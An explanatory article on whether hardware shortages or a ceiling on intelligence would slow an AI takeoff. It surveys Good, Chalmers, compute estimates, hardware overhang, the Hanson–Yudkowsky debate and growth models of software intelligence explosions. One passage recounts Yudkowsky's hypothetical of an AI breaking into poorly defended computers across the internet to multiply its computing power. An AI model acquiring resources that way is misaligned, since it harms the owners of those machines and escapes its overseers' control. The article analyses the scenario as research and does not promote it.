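# Hardware limits on AI takeoff speed and upper bounds on intelligence

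## What would it mean for hardware to limit takeoff, or for intelligence to have an upper bound?

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. This period might last months or decades, and the shorter it is, the faster the takeoff. The main reason to expect a fast takeoff is a feedback loop in which AI systems that can do AI research build systems that are better at it. Part of that loop already exists. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite a figure from the AI company Anthropic that its AI systems did 1% of the research and development work by themselves in March 2026, with only broad human oversight, and 26% by August.

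A shortage of computing hardware could slow this loop. So could an upper bound on intelligence, a level of performance that no system can exceed, whatever its design or resources. People often raise the two together because both seem like reasons for AI progress to stop. But a chip shortage can slow research this year and end when a new factory opens. An upper bound is permanent, though it may be so far above current systems that it doesn't slow progress for a very long time.

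### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the feedback loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man" and predicted what he called an intelligence explosion. He reasoned as follows:

1. People build a machine that surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
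2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So this machine can design a better machine than any person can. Since people designed it, it can design a machine better than itself.
4. The new machine stands in the same position towards its own successor, and the step repeats.
5. Enough repetitions leave human intelligence far behind.

Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good left the repetition implicit. The philosopher David Chalmers made it explicit in *The Singularity* (2010) and identified the argument's weak point, its reliance on what he calls a proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If a 10% gain instead led to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, an endless line of successors would end up only about 21% above its starting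 point.

An upper bound on intelligence would interrupt the argument at step 3 or at one of its repetitions, because there would be no better machine to design. A hardware limit would interrupt it after a machine is designed but before it is working. Good's second step covers design, which is thinking, but testing a design and building the result also take chips, electricity and time. Chalmers counted resource shortages among the "defeaters", circumstances that stop a system from using a capacity it has, though he allowed that they could also be classed as limits on the capacity itself. He expected foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of machines.

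A more intelligent machine is also not necessarily a better researcher. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents received the research questions of unpublished conference papers and did badly at choosing hypotheses and abandoning dead ends. Chan and colleagues cite contrary evidence, including a study in which AI systems sometimes predicted better than human experts which research ideas would work. If this kind of weakness persisted, it would be an obstacle separate from hardware limits and from any upper bound on intelligence.

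None of the five steps includes a date, so to argue for a fast explosion, Chalmers added the premise that the new machines would run on much faster hardware than the brain. He traces a separate argument about speed to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and to a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and that the designers are programs running on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years.

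That sum counts only thinking time. If each new generation of chips also takes a year to manufacture, ten generations take more than ten years, however fast the designers think. Ord proves more generally that capability cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the time taken by each round of improvement shrinks towards zero. Recent work therefore concentrates on software. Chan and colleagues observe that a better program can be used in the research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. They examine the possibility of a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress through better software alone, on existing hardware.

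### Compute, efficiency and effective compute

Compute means computing work, or the hardware that supplies it. Researchers usually count the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. AI companies use compute in three ways. Training compute builds a final model. Inference compute runs finished models, whether to answer customers or do research. Experiment compute tests research ideas, most of which never reach a product.

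The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to run models for users and half for research and development. Epoch AI also found that final training runs took a small share of research and development spending at all three companies it examined. Companies at the frontier have many plausible directions to try, and trying them is expensive.

Better software lets the same chips do more. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when less compute is needed to reach a fixed level of performance. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. The compute needed to match it has since fallen about threefold a year. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A company with ten times the chips and ten times the efficiency has a hundred times the effective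 compute, or two orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more.

Genewein and colleagues apply the same multiplication to the whole field. Each year, chip performance per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending on chips by about 2.5, and efficiency by about 3. Together these multiply to roughly 11, which they round down to 10. If the hardware were frozen, effective compute would still triple every year, provided that researchers kept finding efficiency improvements at the old rate with no new chips to test them on, and most of the hardware question is whether they could.

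### Which input is short?

A limited input is a binding constraint if more of it would speed up progress and more of the other inputs alone would achieve little. For example, a laboratory might have enough chips to run forty experiments a week, but only ten researchers, who each devise and program one experiment a week. It therefore completes ten experiments a week. Doubling the number of researchers would raise this to twenty, but doubling the number of chips would change nothing, so researchers are the binding constraint.

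Now suppose AI researchers join the laboratory, and it devises a thousand experiments a week but has only enough chips to complete forty. Another thousand AI researchers would not raise that number, but doubling the chips would raise it to eighty. Hardware became the binding constraint because the number of researchers multiplied while the number of chips stayed the same. For this reason, the experience of laboratories staffed by people is an uncertain guide to laboratories staffed by AI.

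Real research is less rigid than this. With a thousand ideas and room for forty tests, researchers can pick the most promising forty, or devise cheaper tests. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a softer formula, due to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Under the formula, a hundredfold increase in labour on the same chips makes progress about 12.6 times faster, compared with four times faster in the rigid laboratory. A second hundredfold increase multiplies the speed by about 12.6 again, but has no effect in the rigid laboratory. People who expect hardware to stop a software explosion have in mind something like the rigid laboratory, while those who expect the explosion to go ahead have in mind something closer to the formula.

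AI systems could do the work of a very large number of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10^13 tokens (word fragments) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, the chips could do the daily work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will need about as much computing power to run as today's models. It also doesn't set aside any chips for experiments, which would reduce the number available to run AI researchers.

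Even with unlimited hardware, people could also remain a scarce input. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) proves that research capacity stays finite under unlimited effective compute as long as some tasks still need humans. If machines can do a share α of the tasks, capacity cannot exceed the human workforce divided by (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)), where σ (below 1 in this model) measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. With σ at one half, automating half the tasks raises capacity at most fourfold, and automating nine tenths raises it at most a hundredfold. At full automation the limit disappears. AI researchers disagree about what is scarce. Compute came up as a limiting factor in eleven of the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), while one participant called human time a "massive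 binding constraint" that would disappear once models crossed certain thresholds.

### A bound, a nearby bound and a slowdown

People often conflate three claims: that intelligence has an upper bound, that the bound is near human level, and that progress will slow before reaching that bound.

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that some bound exists. Chan and colleagues take an intelligence explosion seriously but accept that computational and physical limits must eventually end the acceleration, though they regard the distance to those limits as unknown. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to actually become infinite.

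An upper bound on intelligence could be near human level or far above it. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached the maximum or come close to it, and saw little reason to think that human cognition is near the limit of what physics permits. Genewein and colleagues also think a plateau near human level is unlikely, at least for large collectives of AI systems, because machines have advantages that grow with compute, such as speed, memory and exact copying. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), includes a "no human ceiling" assumption that AI progress on a given task will not stop at the level of the most capable human. These are arguments from plausibility, and DeepMind's assumption is about individual tasks. On some tasks the bound is at human level, since a person can already play noughts and crosses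 perfectly.

Nor does a bound imply an early slowdown. Ord uses the standard equation for growth that levels off,

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K,

where A is capability, k the initial growth rate and K the ceiling. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of k(1 − A/K). Put the ceiling at a million times the starting level. When capability has risen a hundred-thousandfold, the growth rate is still 90% of k, and nearly all the slowing comes in the last factor of ten. Real progress need not follow this curve, but the curve is enough to show that a ceiling can exist and have no noticeable effect over most of the climb.

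Progress can also slow when capability has no ceiling. If capability gained one point with every tenfold increase in elapsed time, it would eventually pass any level, but each point would take ten times as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could slow a software explosion, none of which is a ceiling on intelligence: diminishing returns to research, limits on compute and data, tasks that resist automation, and inherently slow processes, such as training runs of three months or more. Ord also distinguishes a limit on the rate of growth from a limit on the level of capability. If each cycle of the research loop takes some minimum time, capability might settle into steady exponential growth, which could still be much faster than anything under human researchers.

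Many ceilings also apply only under certain conditions. Ord separates the limits of intelligence itself from the best that silicon chips could do, the best that neural networks could do, and the best that anyone could train on the available data. An intelligence explosion on today's hardware might stop at the silicon limit, leaving headroom (the distance from present performance to the bound) for anyone who builds a different kind of computer.

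### Two ways of measuring intelligence

Asking whether intelligence in general has an upper bound requires a measure that covers many tasks. Genewein and colleagues start from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as average performance across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks weighted more heavily. Under this definition, it makes sense to look for a most intelligent possible agent. Performance on a single task is a better measure of whether a particular ability, such as chess or weather forecasting, has a ceiling, because an average can keep rising long after performance on some tasks has reached its maximum.

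The hardware question doesn't require a general measure of intelligence. Chalmers showed that the argument for an explosion still works if "intelligence" is replaced with some capacity that improves the ability to create more of itself, along with other abilities that rise with it. Skill at AI research is the obvious candidate. A system could set off a takeoff by being very good at AI research alone, and how much its other abilities would improve is a separate question.

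The choice of scale also affects whether an ability appears to have an upper bound. Ord gives the example of reliability. A system that errs once in a hundred tasks scores 99%, and one that errs once in ten thousand scores 99.99%, so this scale leaves almost no room for further progress. But the average number of tasks between errors rises from 100 to 10,000 with the same improvement, and that measure has no maximum. A score near 100% is therefore not enough to show that an ability is near its limit.

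### The debate since 2000

In the early 2000s the argument drew mostly on the physical limits of computation and estimates of how much computing a brain does. Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) used brain estimates to predict human-level AI by 2030. Between 2008 and 2014 the debate turned to the intelligence explosion itself, beginning with an exchange between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson over how sudden it could be. Chalmers's analysis followed in 2010, and then Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), which has separate sections on speed explosions and on whether intelligence is bounded. From 2023 researchers increasingly used growth models from economics to quantify the feedback loop. By 2026 it was possible to measure acceleration inside AI companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) rests on internal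 evidence, much of which Anthropic redacted before publication. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the assessors estimated the company's progress on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, within a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Tadepalli replied that experiment compute probably grew too, and that accounting for it brings the share due to AI below half.

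## Could the hardware already be sufficient when the software arrives?

A hardware overhang is a stock of existing hardware large enough for AI ability to jump once the right software appears. In that case, a chip shortage can't slow the early part of a takeoff, because the chips already exist. Whether there is an overhang depends on whether the hardware or the software arrives first, and on how much computing power a capable AI system needs.

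### Why late software would mean a faster takeoff

Several early forecasters, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, predicted the date of human-level AI from trends in hardware. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) restates their reasoning: processing power beyond that of the human brain will be cheap within several decades, the software will probably follow within another two decades, and so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060.

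It is doubtful that more hardware leads to better software. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, pointed out that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. Progress may depend on rare insights and on experiments that researchers must do one after another. If so, extra staff would help little, and 10,000 people working for one year probably couldn't match 1,000 people working for ten.

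Shulman and Sandberg asked what each view implies about the moment when researchers first build human-level AI. If hardware is the limiting factor, the first human-level AI will appear as soon as someone can afford to run it, probably on one of the largest computers in the world. Little capacity will be left for a second copy, and the number of copies can grow only as fast as the hardware does. If software is the limiting factor, hardware passes the necessary level and keeps improving while researchers are still working on the software. When they succeed, they can immediately run many copies, or a faster or larger version.

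Suppose that in 2030 a project can afford to run exactly one human-level AI, and that the price of computing halves every two years. If the software isn't ready until 2050, the price will have halved ten times, and the project will be able to run 1,024 of them on the same budget from the first day. Salamon (2011) similarly argued that if software is the bottleneck, the hardware available when it arrives may run an AI much faster than human speed.

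Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early and fairly gradual takeoff, and pessimists a late and sudden one. He found it hard to make a coherent case for a late, smooth takeoff. But if AI progress depends on insights that don't come faster with more researchers, a thousand AI researchers could get stuck just as the humans did. A late takeoff would then be sudden only if the AI researchers thought faster or better than people, or if the steps beyond human level were easier than the steps leading up to it.

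The philosopher Nick Bostrom put these considerations into a ratio in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

*Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, defines optimisation power as the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance as the system's resistance to that effort. If effort increases tenfold and recalcitrance halves, intelligence rises twenty times as fast. If both increase tenfold, the speed doesn't change.

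A hardware overhang lowers recalcitrance, because developers can improve the system just by moving it onto more machines. It also raises optimisation power if the extra copies do AI research. Bostrom distinguished slow takeoffs lasting decades or centuries, moderate ones lasting months or years, and fast ones lasting minutes to days. He thought that if a single missing insight had held AI back, the system "might leapfrog from below to radically above human level" once someone found that insight.

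The ratio organises the argument but doesn't predict a speed, since Bostrom gave no unit for measuring intelligence. A contributor to the *Superintelligence 6* discussion also objected that developers had probably used up any hardware overhang already, and that overhangs are one-off events in any case. Spare machines can produce a jump, but further growth then has to come from better software or new hardware.

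### Could one project leap ahead on ordinary hardware?

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about this in late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Dai and Crowley's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* also records a live debate from June 2011. Yudkowsky thought one project might find the right design and improve suddenly, without waiting for new chips.

In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that "our computing hardware has run so far ahead of AI theory" that getting the theory right could cause a huge, sudden advance. Processors of the time ran at 2 billion cycles a second, while neurons fire perhaps 100 times a second. He suspected that a well-designed AI on a midsize cluster could think faster than a person, even if the cluster did less total computing than a brain.

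He also described how an AI could acquire hardware suddenly. In his example, an AI runs on a thousand processors and is improving so slowly that its planned changes will take fifty years. It then breaks into poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents a large number legally, and gains 10,000 times the computing power. Even if it uses the added power so badly that it works only ten times faster, the changes will take five years instead of fifty. Each later improvement also applies to all the new machines, so the pace may keep rising.

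Yudkowsky's best reason for expecting such a jump came from evolution. Human and chimpanzee brains have similar anatomy, and our ancestors' brains grew about fivefold over five million years, yet humans can do vastly more than chimpanzees. A few design changes might therefore matter a great deal, and an AI could expand onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. He called this only a light suggestion, because five million years is also enough time for many separate adaptations.

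Hanson's best reason came from economic history. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises his view that AI would resemble the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, in which many people improved many technologies over decades or centuries and each invention helped with the next, as gears led to steam engines and then to railways. On this view, a single project adds its insight to a stock of inventions that came mostly from others, who are still adding to it. In his collected debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson begins with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools improve one another, and then considers a real case, the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart. Engelbart's laboratory built remarkable tools in the 1960s, including the mouse, but it never outgrew the rest of the industry.

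The answer depends mainly on whether general intelligence comes mostly from one good design or from many separate skills and pieces of knowledge. Comparing humans with chimpanzees gives some support to both views. A modest change in brains came first, but people then took tens of thousands of years to accumulate the technology that now sets them apart.

### How much computing matches a human brain?

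Judging whether existing hardware is enough requires an estimate of how much is needed. The human brain is the usual benchmark, and estimates based on it differ partly because they count different things.

Moravec's 1998 estimate started from the retina, which detects edges and motion. Computer vision programs could already imitate this work, and he calculated that it took about 10^9 instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so he estimated that the whole brain would need 10^14. In 2005 Ray Kurzweil used a similar method on several brain regions and estimated that reproducing what the brain does would take 10^16 calculations a second. Simulating the individual connections between neurons would take about 10^19, by his estimate.

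For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and compared four methods. He relied most on counting the signals that pass between neurons. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses (the connections between neurons), and each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals a second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. At 1 to 100 floating-point operations (FLOP) per signal, that comes to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s would be needed.

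These figures estimate how much computation would be enough, and a more efficient program might need much less. They also assume adequate memory and fast enough connections to it, which are often the tighter limits in practice. With those reservations, the hardware for a brain's worth of computation was already affordable in 2020. Carlsmith listed a chip that performed 10^14 FLOP/s and cost about $10,000, so ten of them would supply his central figure for about $100,000.

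Even with enough hardware to run a mind, people would still need to know what software to run. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

In machine learning, developers create the software by training a system, which means running it repeatedly while adjusting it. Training takes far more computation than running the finished system once. Carlsmith's example is an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much.

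The rough human equivalent of an AI's training compute is the computing a person's brain does while growing up. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* puts thirty years of it at 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, mostly in 2022. That is above the range for the brain, yet GPT-4 could not do everything an adult can. Either the estimates for the brain are too low, or the brain learns more from the same amount of computing. If the brain learns more efficiently, the hardware for a human-level AI may have existed for years.

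### A new kind of AI or more of the same?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks the hardware is already sufficient. He argued in 2025 that large language models are the wrong kind of system, and that a much more powerful, more brain-like kind has yet to be discovered. His main evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as a largely uniform learning algorithm, simple enough for a small genome to specify. Humans invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design.

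Byrnes expects an AGI to run at human speed on a single gaming graphics card. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he starts from Carlsmith's count of signals in the brain and lowers it to an upper bound of 10^14 FLOP/s, close to the 8.3 × 10^13 of an RTX 4090. He also estimates that the brain stores at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or 12.5 gigabytes, which would fit in that card's memory. One reader objected that the brain and a graphics card are too different to equate in this way, because only a small fraction of synapses are active at any moment and a graphics card handles such scattered work much less efficiently than its arithmetic speed implies.

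Byrnes guesses that training would take a thousandth of the compute developers used for language models in 2022, or about 2 × 10^22 FLOP if GPT-4 is the comparison. Ten modern data-centre chips performing 10^15 FLOP/s each would finish that in just over three weeks. He also thinks that getting from the first clearly impressive version to superintelligence would require between zero and thirty person-years of research, which might take two years at most. A system that learns for itself, without copying human text, has to do most of the hard work before it is useful, and he sees nothing that would then stop it near human level. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance would be so low that takeoff would be sudden even with no increase in effort.

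Byrnes concedes that technologies with huge profit potential rarely go undiscovered for years, which is a reason to doubt that companies have missed one this valuable. But he gives Bitcoin and wheeled suitcases as exceptions, and he compares the missing idea to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians have not found despite a million-dollar prize. Language models might also find the new kind of AI themselves, though Byrnes thinks this is unlikely.

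Tom Davidson's 2023 model for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy assumes instead that developers will reach human-level AI by improving and scaling up current methods, and that ability rises with effective compute. Davidson measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. His best guess is that training the second takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the first, though he considers anything from ten times to a hundred million times plausible.

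One piece of evidence for this gap is that GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size, a 90,000-fold increase in total, might cross the gap. Growing investment alone would raise effective compute by about half an order of magnitude a year, so crossing four orders of magnitude would take eight years. Partly automated research would shorten this to about five years. When Davidson varied his assumptions across 10,000 simulations, the median fell to about three years, with a tenth of the runs below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5.

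This takeoff is smoother than Byrnes's because weaker systems come first, and people use them and buy chips for them. The hardware is already in use when the final system arrives. But smooth growth can still be fast. Davidson expected less than a year between AI that can do every cognitive task as well as a professional and AI that greatly surpasses people.

Davidson's best guess was that training human-level AI with 2020 methods would take 10^36 FLOP, more than ten trillion times Byrnes's figure. Most of the difference comes from how much better Byrnes thinks an undiscovered method could be.

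Large models have so far followed Davidson's pattern more closely. Their abilities have grown with larger training runs and better methods, at several companies that spend heavily on chips. Partial automation has also come before full automation. Anthropic, for example, estimates that by August 2026 its AI systems led about a quarter of its research. This is hard to reconcile with Byrnes's expectation that language models would remain research tools like search engines and never become autonomous researchers. It doesn't refute his main claim, since a more efficient kind of AI could still be developed, and far more hardware would be available for it than in 2025.

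The same record suggests that Davidson's compute requirement was too high. In his best-guess scenario, AI can automate a fifth of all cognitive work at 10^32 FLOP, measured at 2020 efficiency. If efficiency tripled in each of the two years before GPT-4, and effective compute then grew tenfold a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues give for the field, the largest runs in late 2026 would use roughly 2 × 10^30 FLOP, about a fiftieth of that requirement. The comparison is loose, because leading a quarter of the research at one company is different from automating a fifth of all cognitive work. Lowering the median requirement for human-level AI to about 10^31 FLOP shortened Davidson's median takeoff from 2.9 years to 1.7.

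In the older debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson has so far been right that no small project would leap ahead of a large industry. But a single general training method has produced models that write, program and do mathematics, which fits Yudkowsky's idea of a general ability better than it fits the idea of a long series of separate inventions. Yudkowsky later wrote that deep learning had advanced faster and earlier than in the scenario he had defended against Hanson.

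### How many copies could a training cluster run?

One kind of hardware overhang remains even if every chip is in use. Training a model takes much more computation than running it, so the computers that trained it can then run a great many copies.

Let N be the number of parameters in a model (the numbers that training adjusts) and D the number of tokens in its training data. To process one token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N FLOP. Training also has to work out how to adjust each parameter, which takes roughly another 4N, so the whole run costs about 6ND. If it takes T seconds, the cluster performs 6ND/T FLOP each second. Dividing this by the 2N needed for each token gives the rate at which the same cluster can run the finished model:

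(6ND/T) / 2N = 3D/T tokens per second.

The model's size cancels out. With 15 trillion training tokens and a run of 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the cluster's output rate is about 5.8 million tokens a second. If one worker's output corresponds to 10 tokens a second, the cluster can replace about 580,000 people working around the clock.

The overhang grows with the ratio of the compute needed to train an AI to the compute needed to run it. Suppose an AI could learn as a person does, with training that took no more compute than running it for thirty years. A cluster that completed this training in 90 days could run only about 120 copies, because thirty years is about 120 times 90 days. Davidson's best guesses, 10^36 FLOP for training and 10^16 FLOP/s for running, give a far higher ratio. A cluster that finished that training in about four months could run some 10 trillion copies, the figure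 he gives. He suggested that developers would use some of this spare compute early, by letting a weaker model think for longer, and could then reach full automation with a training run ten to a thousand times smaller.

Byrnes thinks the training cluster would be tiny and could run only a few copies. The overhang would be all the other chips in the world, which he expects could run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs.

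The figure of 580,000 assumes that chips work as efficiently when running a model as when training it. But a model writes its output one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. Long documents also take more computation than 2N per token. Both would reduce the number of copies, as would a higher token count per worker. The AI research tasks behind Chan and colleagues' estimate took at least 17 tokens a second, which would cut the total to about 330,000. However, a company owns many more chips than it uses for one training run, and Chan and colleagues' figure for all of OpenAI's chips is twenty times what this cluster would produce.

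The calculation also assumes that each copy can do a worker's job. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, so 580,000 of them may have fewer different ideas than the same number of people.

If the workers are AI researchers, they will also need chips for experiments. If the company sets aside half the cluster for this, it can run 290,000 researchers on the other half, each with only as much experiment compute as it takes to run one copy of the model. A single researcher would need about 140,000 years to repeat the original training run with that share, so the researchers would have to pool their chips or learn what they need from much smaller tests.

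## Can software research keep accelerating on fixed hardware?

Suppose AI systems take over all the research at an AI company, and the company buys no more chips. Each software improvement lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who look for further improvements. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. Progress speeds up if the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty of finding the remaining improvements, and slows down if the difficulty grows faster.

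### A model of the feedback loop

Most attempts to quantify this loop start from a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. If S is algorithmic efficiency and R is the amount of research under way, then

dS/dt = a × R × S^(1 − β),

where a is a constant and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing by S gives a growth rate of aR/S^β. When β is above zero, a team of fixed size improves the software by a smaller percentage each year, because S^β keeps rising.

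The returns to software research, r, are the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. In this version of the model, r equals 1/β. If a field has accumulated 1,000 researcher-years and r is 2, the next 1,000 researcher-years will double efficiency twice, making it four times as high.

Once AI systems do the research, doubling the efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many researchers, so R rises in proportion to S. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but a workforce twice as large does it. It therefore takes

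2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long. With r at 2, each doubling needs 1.41 times as much research as the last and takes 0.71 times as long. If r is exactly 1, the extra difficulty and the extra workforce cancel out, and growth is steady. The table shows what happens when the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) | Long-run result |
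|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% shorter | 19.8 months | infinite efficiency after about 20 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 37.7 months | infinite efficiency after about 55 months |
| 1 | the same | 60 months | steady exponential growth |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 147.7 months | growth that slows but never stops |

The model's singularity is the point at which efficiency becomes infinite because each doubling takes less time than the last, as in Solomonoff's argument about hardware. No real software could reach it. Carlsmith's central estimate for matching the human brain was 10^15 operations a second, and fifty doublings of efficiency would reduce that to about one, so a pocket calculator could run a human-level mind. With r at 2, the model reaches this absurd result less than two seconds before the singularity, when each doubling takes under a second. The equation has no term for the minimum computation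 a task requires or the minimum time an experiment takes. The model can be informative about the first several doublings, but its date for the singularity isn't a forecast.

The table also assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work in the same time. In practice, they duplicate some of each other's work and share a fixed supply of chips for experiments. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden allow for both effects in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). In their version, each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last, and their median value for p is 0.3. Progress still accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when r is below 1, but both changes are more gradual. With r at 1.2 and a first doubling of six months, each doubling is only about 3% shorter than the last, and the singularity moves from 55 months to almost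 15 years.

### Do harder ideas rule out an explosion?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues against an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). The hypothesis is that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate, through many rounds of self-improvement, until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad thinks such a strong claim needs very strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect growth to slow instead, including that good ideas get harder to find.

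The main evidence for this is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2020), which compared research effort with results. The density of computer chips doubled about every two years for decades, but by 2014 keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the whole US economy, research productivity (the growth rate obtained per unit of research effort) halved about every 13 years.

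These findings show that β is above zero, which is already part of the growth model. An explosion requires only that β be below 1. For chips, a well-known example of ideas getting harder to find, β was far below 1. Density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort doubled a little over four times, so r was about 5, well above the threshold. A fixed team would have needed about 15% longer for each doubling than the one before. But if the number of chip researchers had also doubled with every doubling of density, each doubling would have taken 43% less time than the last.

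The results for the whole economy are much less favourable. Bloom and colleagues estimate β there at about 3, which puts r at about a third. In the model, each doubling would then take about four times as long as the last. Thorstad is right about the software explosion if AI research resembles the wider economy, but diminishing returns alone won't prevent the explosion if AI research resembles chip design. Settling the matter requires a measurement for AI software, not just the general observation that ideas get harder to find.

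Thorstad also argues that ability grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, for example, exponential growth in computing power has led to roughly linear gains in playing strength. If an AI system gains one point of ability each time its efficiency doubles, then with r at 2, the first point takes six months, the second about four and the third three, so its ability accelerates too. But if efficiency can double only thirty times before the software is as good as possible, the system gains only thirty points in total. Thorstad's observation is therefore a better argument against a very large explosion than against acceleration.

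His remaining objections are that research has bottlenecks and that machines need physical resources. The simple model omits both because it assumes that more AI researchers can substitute for any other scarce resource.

### Estimates of r for AI software

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research input over the same period. If efficiency doubled three times while the workforce doubled twice, r would be 1.5. (When the workforce grows steadily, cumulative research grows at the same rate.)

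One of the lowest estimates of r, 0.83, comes from chess and falls just below the threshold. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, based it on the records of Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Stockfish's developers publish tests of successive versions, along with figures for how much playing strength a faster computer adds, so an improvement in the program can be expressed as an equivalent gain in computer speed. These records are unusually good, but Stockfish is a small project and only part of the program resembles modern AI.

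In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson collected estimates of efficiency growth in several areas of AI and divided them by the growth of research input. The resulting ratios were between 1 and 4. In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill estimated ratios of 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision.

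Davidson and Houlden began with an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and adjusted it in five steps:

1. They doubled it to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable models, which they judged to be more useful than extra copies of the old ones.
2. They raised it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompting.
3. They lowered it to 3, because the past gains came while researchers had a growing supply of compute for experiments.
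4. They lowered it to 1.7, because larger hardware may have opened up easy new improvements that researchers on fixed hardware wouldn't find.
5. They lowered it to 1.2, because returns will probably have worsened by the time AI can do all the research.

Without the first step, which doubles the estimate, the other adjustments would end at about 0.6, below the threshold. Davidson and Houlden based the doubling on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, but neither directly measures how much more useful a better AI researcher is than two copies of a worse one. Their final range of 0.4 to 3.6 represents the evidence more fairly than the central figure.

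| Source | Basis | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Estimating Idea Production* | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | several areas of AI | none | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |

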